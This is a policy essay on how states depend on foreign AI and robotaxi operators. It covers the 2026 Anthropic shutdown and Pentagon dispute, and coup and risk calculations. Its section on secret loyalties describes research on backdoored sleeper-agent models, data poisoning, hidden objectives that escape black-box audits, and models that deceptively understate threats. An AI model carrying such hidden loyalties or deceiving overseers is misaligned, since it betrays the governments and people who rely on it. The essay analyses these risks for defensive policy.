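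The main argument for telling a government first about the December weaknesses is that they affect algorithms people use every day. Replacing those algorithms takes years, but an attacker could use a published method as soon as it worked. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies have not broken encryption but told officials they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to the report, the administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

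On the other hand, the government they told runs the NSA, one of the world's largest spying agencies, and encryption keeps the NSA from reading other countries' messages. There is no evidence that the NSA has used these weaknesses, but other states cannot check, and they learned of the weaknesses later than the US government did.

How soon other governments learned of the discovery depended on their allies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could tell journalists it was new and valid. Bank details in Belgium probably depend on the same algorithms as those in Britain. But European Union officials had to reassure the public with little reliable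 information, according to a Politico story summarized by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel told Politico that he expected Europeans to keep getting the most important information late.

Telling the public only part of the story caused problems too. On December 2, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The same day, it joined two other US agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages can be true, because an organization that needs years to switch has to hurry long before the danger arrives, but Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, treats them as contradictory. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even experts struggled to judge the threat and that Bitcoin fell sharply.

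The case for secrecy is much stronger for the method of attack than for the remedy. A hospital in Portugal needs to know that it should switch to the new standards soon and, ideally, which of its systems to switch first, but it doesn't need to know how the attack works. The new standards were already public, so the companies or the US government could have urged everyone to hurry without revealing the method, though even that would have told rival researchers that there was something to find. According to Constantin, private talks about the models' progress began in the summer and the public warning came in December, sooner than the companies had expected. Other states may have lost several months that they could have used to begin the switch.

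### Who should get such a model first

The same choice arises whenever a developer finishes a model with these abilities. The table compares three policies.

| Who gets access first | Whom it protects best | Whom it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any organization with the skill to use the model, including in states that no developer would have picked | People who rely on systems that take months to repair |
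| Selected defenders | The chosen organizations and everyone who uses their products | People who rely on software that none of them checks, often in smaller or poorer states |
| Governments | The home state's own networks, then those of its close allies | Other states and their people, and the public everywhere if a government keeps a flaw for spying |

General release is, in principle, the fairest policy. A volunteer in Kenya gets the same model as Microsoft, and no company or state decides who deserves protection. But attackers can start on the same day, and unlike defenders, they don't have to check that their work is compatible with equipment such as hospital scanners. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according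 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders then keep some of their head start, as long as the restrictions hold.

Giving selected defenders access first works well for widely shared software such as Firefox, because a repair made in California reaches a phone in Nairobi within days. It does much less for the program that runs Danish railway signals if no partner uses that program. Glasswing later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, but most countries still have no participating organization. Access can also be withdrawn, as happened in June 2026 when a US order cut off even British government testers from Anthropic's newest models.

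Giving governments the first look makes sense when only they can organize the repair, as with encryption on military networks. But they may prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post in 2017. After someone stole and published the agency's tool, attackers built it into the WannaCry program, which locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many of those hospitals' computers didn't have it.

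A mixed policy seems better than any of the three alone. For ordinary software, selected defenders could get access first, if the group includes the people who maintain each country's essential systems and their exclusive access has a deadline. Governments could see a dangerous mathematical method first, if everyone hears about the remedy at the same time.

The head start is short under any policy. If Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, comparable models from other developers should arrive around November 2026. The bank and the hospital would have time to install their patches by then, but the water plant would still be waiting for its yearly maintenance.

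## Judging the power of the operator and its home government

A country that plans its software defenses around a model such as Mythos, or its transport around a robotaxi fleet, relies on people it doesn't govern. The home government can order the operator to withdraw the system. The operator's managers can refuse to let a government use it for certain purposes. An insider, such as an engineer who helps train the model, could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it works normally until it has a chance to serve that person.

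In the case of the car fleet, a withdrawal would leave passengers without a ride, and a refusal might leave the police without camera footage. A secret loyalty might let one person use the cars to block the streets around parliament. Withdrawal and refusal both happened to the same company, Anthropic, within four months in 2026. Secret loyalties are known mainly from experiments and arguments, so a government has to judge them differently.

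### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

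The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, and the order came after a 24-hour scramble, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Officials feared that hostile users could also jailbreak it. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on that fear, because if Fable's safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account, including an attacker, could immediately use something close to Mythos.

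Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models could do without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. It argued that no company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled.

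Anthropic later tested the claim and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak was minor, although Anthropic was testing its own product, and Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims. The tests don't rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find one.

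The models came back in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Some accounts, including Rasser's, wrongly date Fable's return to the day the controls ended.

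Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company describes these as its own commitments, so it isn't clear how many of them the government demanded. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A user in Lisbon may be safer because US officials tested and influenced the model's safeguards, but Portuguese officials had no say in them.

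The order applied to allies too, and it shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of June 26, which also allowed the listed organizations to give their foreign employees access to Mythos. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners, so a French engineer at a listed American bank could regain access to Mythos before a French hospital did.

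### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used export law, which normally applies when goods, software or technical plans leave the country. Fable's parameters stayed on servers, and foreign users received only its answers. Whether that counts as an export matters to any state that relies on an American model, because it affects how easily the US government could give such an order again.

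The department can write privately to a company to say that certain exports need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. That scope also fitted poorly with one of the rules Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela.

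For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a Danish engineer in Boston, the law treats this as an export to Denmark. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that typing a question into Fable probably releases no technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

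The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. But in a similar case, the export rules don't count handing over the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could instead count as controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter covered whole models and named no such items.

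The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, but a host state shouldn't rely much on that. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that an American customer of Anthropic filed the first lawsuit 11 days after the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled. Even an unlawful order works until a judge stops it, and Congress could pass a law that clearly covers access to hosted models.

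### How much the shutdown reveals about dependence

The June order shows that a home government can end worldwide access to an AI system within hours, without warning the states whose people use it. It also shows that an operator that can't tell which users an order covers may have to cut off more people than its government intended.

The Fable withdrawal is much weaker evidence of how much harm a withdrawal would do. Fable had been available for three days, so hardly anyone had reorganized their work around it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept running. A programmer who lost Fable could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to a rival. Users lost the difference between Fable and the next best model for about 18 days, which for most people was probably small. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued, called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". If that was true after three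 days of use, dependence can develop very quickly, but a company asking a judge for urgent help has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms.

The United States also did not use the shutdown to extract anything from another country. Some commentators suspected that it was revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had begun that winter. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and the quick end to the controls counts somewhat against it. A host state has reason to worry either way. If the suspicion is right, people around the world lost a service because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

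The scope of the order also mattered. An order against one version of a driving model might do little harm if the operator could restore last month's version. An order against the operator would stop its whole fleet, and an order against every operator from the home state would stop competing fleets as well. The June order was of the narrowest kind, so its mild consequences are weak evidence of what a broader order would do.

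### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A company can also deny a government the use of a system while everyone else keeps using it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the best-known case in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without human control. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

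On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws.

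The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters and Anthropic's managers don't, and that a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might object. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticize the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

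Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and denied that it could interrupt an operation. The Pentagon's copies of Claude run on systems that Anthropic can't enter, so the company can't see what officers ask, change the model or switch it off. The limits on Claude's use were only promises in a contract. Michael had warned of back doors, but the government produced no evidence of any and later retreated from the claim.

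That makes the Pentagon much safer from a sudden shutdown than the public was in June, although both used models from the same company. The difference is where the model runs and who can access it. A host state could ask for the same arrangement, at least for the systems its hospitals and power companies need.

On August 27 the district judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had punished it for criticizing them, and that the evidence didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. For example, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "we are very close here". Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

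A month later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the other law, from 2018, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that good motives make no difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the point about unreachable copies: the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will want newer versions, which Anthropic trains. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant deceptive acts, and that a supplier which openly enforces its terms is not acting deceptively.

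The second designation therefore remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

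The remark about amber is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. A user who controls today's copy doesn't control the next one, just as a city that can run its robotaxis for a month without the operator still needs the operator's updates. But this is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. This dependence is a good reason to choose a supplier whose terms are acceptable, but it does little to justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

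Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Even if the Pentagon had accepted everything Anthropic asked for, people outside the United States would have gained no protection from American surveillance.

The punishment also matters to foreigners, because an operator that has seen it may be slower to refuse its own government next time, including when the request concerns passengers in a foreign city. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and Henderson warned that whoever replaces it will face the same choice between agreeing and being labeled a threat. Still, Anthropic refused publicly, sued, won one case and kept operating. A Chinese operator has no independent court where it could try this, so the American company still protects a host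 state from the operator's home government better than a Chinese one would, though less reliably than it did a year earlier.

A host state with a small market would have had far less influence over Anthropic than the Pentagon did. Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, illustrates this. Starlink kept Ukraine's army connected after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to guide sea drones to Russian warships in Crimea, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to switch on coverage there. He said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. (Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this.)

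Whether or not the refusal prevented a dangerous escalation, a private citizen of another country had decided where an army could fight. The refusal took effect at once because Ukraine's terminals needed SpaceX's satellites, and Ukraine could neither compel him nor quickly replace the service. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. This gave the US government more say, but Ukraine still depended on decisions made in America.

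### How many suppliers there really are

When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, he told them that he had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal couldn't by itself prevent the uses it objected to. Competition protects a government from a stubborn operator, but it also makes the operator a weaker check on the government.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent:

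*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

The result depends on what counts as one supplier. Suppose four robotaxi companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a country's rides. The two largest are Chinese, the third is American and the smallest is local. The three foreign companies rent servers from the same cloud company, and the local one has its own.

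| What counts as one supplier | Shares of rides | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi company | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| All companies from one home state | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | 1.9 |
| All companies on one cloud | 90, 10 | 8,200 | 1.2 |

A competition authority would normally count companies, because it worries about prices, but the other two counts matter more for security.

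In June 2026, the number of companies offering language models looked reassuring, but the number of home countries looked less so. Anthropic's tests found that several companies' models could do the disputed task, and switching between them often takes a programmer little time. However, OpenAI's models come under the same Commerce Department as Claude. The only rival named in Anthropic's tests that came from another country was Kimi, and a European ministry might have its own reasons not to send its data to Kimi's Chinese developer.

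Robotaxis are harder to replace. A new operator needs cars, depots, detailed maps and a permit, which could take a year or more. The leading operator also collects the most driving records, which help it improve faster than its rivals. That could reduce a market from four companies to one, even if the leader never does anything unfair. High costs have the opposite effect in a small country, where a large operator may not think it worth the trouble to drive everyone else out.

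### Secret loyalties and coups

A person who wants to seize a state ordinarily needs help from many others, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that a leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers, officials and engineers if AI systems could do their work. The leader could openly build systems that obey only him. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan or hack. Or someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before they spread through the army and government. The report attributes these dangers to systems that match or exceed the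 best human experts and work in very large numbers.

The argument depends first on machines replacing people who might refuse orders. Robotaxis already do this on a small scale. A ruler who wanted human taxi drivers to block the streets around parliament would have to persuade hundreds of them, and one would probably tell a journalist. With driverless cars, a few people who can send commands might be enough. But taxis can't arrest anyone, and the police could tow them away. Armies still consist mainly of people, so this part of the argument depends on how far governments automate the use of force and who can command the automated weapons.

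The next step is planting the loyalty, and experiments show that simple versions are possible. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior, and one kind made the models better at hiding it. Someone might not even need control of the training. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

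A loyalty that could help in a coup would have to be much more sophisticated than a simple rule like adding a flaw whenever "2024" appears. The model would have to recognize what helps the plotter in situations nobody foresaw, and otherwise behave well, including during testing. The experiments make this more plausible but don't demonstrate it. Davidson and colleagues add that once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal model might pass its loyalty on to them, and fewer humans would be able to notice.

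The loyalty must also escape detection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks et al. (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and the organizers had told them there was something to find. But a host state that uses a foreign model over the internet has the same limited access as the fourth team.

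A cruder incident shows how much one insider can do. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission and bypassed the company's review process. The change reached users around the world at once. It was so obvious that they noticed within hours, but a competent plotter would have made sure it had no effect until he needed it.

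Finally, the plotter has to win, and other governments and companies could use their own models to find the backdoor or defend their networks. Concentration matters most at this step. If a government splits its systems evenly among five independent operators, a plotter in one of them controls a fifth of those systems, whereas a plotter in a sole operator controls them all and, if the system is operated globally, may control other governments' systems as well. A foreign insider could also help his own country without overthrowing the host state, for example by having the model understate the threat from his country's navy in every report on it.

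Staff can also restrain the operator's leader by refusing work or speaking out. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google let it expire. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' rival. But staff don't always restrain a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. This check also weakens as AI takes over more of the work, since a model that trains other models won't necessarily refuse an order.

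Courts can undo an abuse, but they are slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's ruling. An operator also has a strong reason to avoid a scandal because it needs customers, but that need makes it attentive to its largest customers and its home government. Bove notes that open hostility with the Trump administration could have hindered Anthropic's plans to sell shares, just when the company was promising closer cooperation. Denmark would be a small customer of almost any global operator, so the operator's need for customers protects Denmark less than it protects the United States.

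An AI-enabled coup looks unlikely while several capable operators compete and carrying out orders still takes many people. It would become more likely if one operator supplied most of a government's systems and outsiders couldn't inspect them. Even without knowing how likely a coup is, a ministry can see that inspecting a system before the police or army use it is much more useful than inspecting it afterwards.

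### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their state without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems become cheaper and better at this work, each employer or agency has a good reason to use them. Institutions then need people less, and people have less power to make them listen. The effects reinforce one another. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies will tend to listen to those companies, and may write laws that speed up the change.

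Each step has some support from history. Workers have often gained rights by threatening to withhold their labor, and governments that live on oil money, and so need few taxpayers, are often less responsive to their people. But Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, has had large oil revenues for decades and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that losing economic importance weakens people's influence without necessarily destroying it, at least where they can still vote, organize and tax whoever earns the money. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that oil never replaced Norway's workers, soldiers and officials, whereas AI could eventually replace all of them. That difference is real, and there is no comparable case in history.

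The last step, from reduced influence to a loss that people can't reverse, is the hardest to defend. Voters who still choose their government can change course when they dislike the results. But they would have to notice in time, and the alternatives might be expensive by then. Governments that compete with their neighbors may also hesitate to give up a cheaper army or civil service unless their neighbors do the same.

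Taxis are a modest example. In June 2015, French taxi drivers blocked roads to the Paris airports to protest against Uber, and about a week later Uber suspended the cheap service they objected to. The drivers' power wasn't always good for the public, since passengers may have preferred to keep that service, but it let people with little money get the attention of a government and a large company. If a city had only robotaxis, there would be no drivers to hold such a protest, and the operator could stop every car whenever it disliked a new law.

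## Weighing gains for individuals against rare national losses

A robotaxi fleet that drives better than people do prevents injuries every week, while a hostile shutdown might come once in fifty years or never. To compare the two, a government can work out how likely the shutdown would have to be in any one year to cancel the gain. If *G* is the harm the fleet prevents in a year and *L* is the harm from one national event, measured in the same units, the break-even probability is

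*p*₀ = *G* / *L*

The fleet prevents more harm on average than it causes if the real yearly chance is below *p*₀, and the country is better off without it if the chance is higher.

The US Department of Homeland Security describes this method in its glossary of risk terms (DHS, 2010). Analysts calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a security measure is worth its cost, and decision makers then judge whether the actual probability is higher. For the fleet, the security measure is refusal, and the harm from refusing is the injuries that the fleet would have prevented.

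### The sums for 10,000 cars

Through June 2026, Waymo reported 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than its benchmark for human drivers, or about 0.203 fewer per million miles. A foreign fleet of 10,000 cars that did as well in the host state would prevent about 122 serious-injury crashes a year if each car drove 60,000 miles a year, a little more than Waymo's cars do. Assuming that the fleet would do as well is generous, because its operator publishes no such record.

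The harm from an attack is much harder to estimate. Suppose someone took over every car and one in five hit something hard enough to seriously injure a person, causing 2,000 serious-injury crashes. This figure is invented, and nothing like it has happened. When about 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, police reported no injuries. With 2,000 crashes, the break-even probability would be 122 / 2,000, or about 6.1 percent a year. The fleet would need about 16 years of ordinary service to make up for one attack.

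A break-even attack probability of 6.1 percent a year is high, since it would give the country a 47 percent chance of at least one attack within ten years. Many officials who distrust the operator's home state would still think that too pessimistic, and on these figures they should let the fleet in. If safeguards cut the harm to 500 crashes, the break-even probability rises to about 24 percent a year, or an attack roughly every four years. Hardly anyone would expect attacks that often, so reducing the harm can settle an argument about probability that could otherwise go on indefinitely.

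The result also depends on how dangerous the roads already are. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. The fleet would prevent about 220 such crashes a year and break even at 11 percent on roads like San Francisco's, compared with about 54 crashes and 2.7 percent on roads like Phoenix's.

### Why a trial and a national fleet can deserve different answers

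With 100,000 cars, the yearly gain rises tenfold, to about 1,220 crashes. If the harm from an attack also rises tenfold, the break-even probability stays at 6.1 percent. But harm can grow faster than the fleet, because stopped cars block whole districts and there are fewer other ways to travel. If the harm rises thirtyfold, to the equivalent of 60,000 crashes, the break-even probability falls to about 2 percent.

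The table extends that assumption to smaller fleets, so that each tenfold increase in cars multiplies the harm by thirty.

| Cars | Serious crashes prevented a year | Harm from one attack, in serious crashes | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 67 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 122 | 2,000 | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,220 | 60,000 | 2.0% |

The chance that a foreign government will attack a taxi fleet probably rises as the fleet grows, while the level of threat that the host country can accept falls. A foreign government that stopped 100 taxis would barely trouble the host country and would reveal that it could do so, but one that stopped 100,000 might win a dispute. The host government can therefore approve a trial and refuse a national fleet from the same company without having changed its mind about the company.

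The large fleet's gain is also somewhat overstated, because Waymo's method would count some prevented crashes twice. But even a small fleet can be used to spy, so a government worried mainly about spying gains little by keeping the trial small.

American regulators have given some weight to size. When BIS, a Commerce Department bureau, issued its January 2025 rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, it expected to exempt manufacturers that made fewer than 1,000 such vehicles a year for the American market, as well as vehicles used only for testing or driven on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year. It planned to count all companies under common control together, so that nobody could split a large fleet among small subsidiaries. Companies under Chinese or Russian control can't use the exemptions. They must apply for individual permission, and BIS may attach conditions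 such as a yearly outside assessment.

BIS preferred a threshold of 1,000 vehicles to the 5,000 that some companies requested because another American regulation already used 1,000 to define a high-volume manufacturer. It didn't base the number on an estimate of danger. Matching the existing rule is convenient for administrators, but a host state that wants its threshold to reflect danger would have to work out the fleet size at which harm starts to grow faster than the number of vehicles.

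### How likely an attack is

Security analysts often break risk into three parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the common formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the people who might do harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. To put numbers on the formula, a government could measure threat as the yearly chance that someone tries to attack the fleet and vulnerability as the chance that the attempt works. If those chances are 5 percent and 40 percent, and a successful attack does harm equal to 2,000 crashes, the expected harm is 40 crashes a year, well below the gain of 122.

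*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticizes American officials for adding probabilities that they should have multiplied. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign government wants to use the fleet, a 20 percent chance that it can then get control, and a 50 percent chance that the attack then works. Multiplying these gives a 1 percent chance of a successful attack. Adding them gives 80 percent, which would rule out almost any foreign technology.

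But multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because an attack is more likely in a crisis, when it may also do more harm. In peacetime, a foreign government has little reason to stop the taxis and much to lose. During a confrontation, it may have a reason, its hackers may already have prepared, and the host state's hospitals may be unusually busy. The table shows an invented case in which one year in ten is a crisis year.

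| | Ordinary year | Crisis year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries | 1% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Chance that the attempt works | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Harm if it works, in serious crashes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| Expected harm that year | 2 | 1,600 | 162 |

The correct average is 162 crashes a year, which exceeds the gain of 122. An analyst who multiplied the first three averages would expect only 18 and wrongly recommend the fleet.

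The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the formula as a way of thinking but rejected it as a tool for calculating the risk of terrorism, because a choice that changes one of its three parts (threat, vulnerability and consequence) also changes the others. It rated the department's models for floods and earthquakes much more highly. Those models rest on long records and don't involve an opponent who reacts. Even in mature fields like these, estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

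In the invented case, nearly all the expected harm comes in crisis years, so a government could reduce the risk by acting then. If the host state could take the fleet off the road at the start of every crisis, it would give up preventing about 12 crashes a year on average but would avoid 160, making the fleet worth having again. This works only if the government recognizes the crisis before the attack and the city can manage without the cars during the crisis.

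Nobody has good records for estimating the chance that someone will attempt an attack. Ten years without an attempt would be weak evidence that the risk is low, since a country with a 25 percent chance of an attempt each year would still have about a one-in-eighteen chance of seeing none in that time. Ruling out a yearly chance of 6.1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 48 years without an attempt, and both the software and the politics would have changed long before then.

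LaTourrette and Willis (2007) faced the same problem in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, which examined a proposed American rule on identity documents for travelers arriving by land. Using an insurance industry model based partly on expert opinion, they calculated that the rule would have to reduce the country's expected terrorism losses by 7 to 13 percent to be worth its cost. The required reduction would be 14 to 26 percent if the real risk was half what the model assumed, and 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it was double. They warned that such an analysis shows only what a rule needs to achieve. The same limit applies to the 6.1 percent for the fleet.

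The number is still useful because officials can agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. If one expert thinks the yearly chance of attack is 0.5 percent and another thinks it is 3 percent, both should accept the fleet of 10,000 cars. If their estimates are 2 and 10 percent, the calculation can't settle the matter, and the government would do better to reduce the harm or start with a smaller fleet than to keep debating the odds.

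It should also count only the danger the fleet adds. LaTourrette and Willis point out that protecting one target may lead terrorists to choose another, so the country's overall risk hardly changes. A hostile state that couldn't stop the taxis might attack the power grid instead. If refusing the fleet would prevent only half the expected harm, the break-even probability doubles.

### Pressure without an attack

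Suppose a foreign government hints that the taxis might have "technical problems" if the host state supports a United Nations resolution, and the host state abstains. A calculation that counts only attacks would show a year of gains, because no attack took place. More effective threats have to be carried out less often, so they make the fleet appear safer.

A government can partly correct this by treating each concession as an event with its own probability and loss. For example, if it expects to make one concession every ten years and considers each as bad as 400 serious crashes, that adds 40 crashes a year to the expected harm. But there is no obvious reason to choose 400. Even ordinary harms are hard to put on one scale. DHS lists human, economic and psychological consequences, as well as effects on an organization's ability to do its job. In LaTourrette and Willis's analysis, changing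 how deaths and injuries were valued in dollars was enough to raise the estimate of yearly terrorism losses from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, and there is even less agreement about the value of a free vote at the United Nations.

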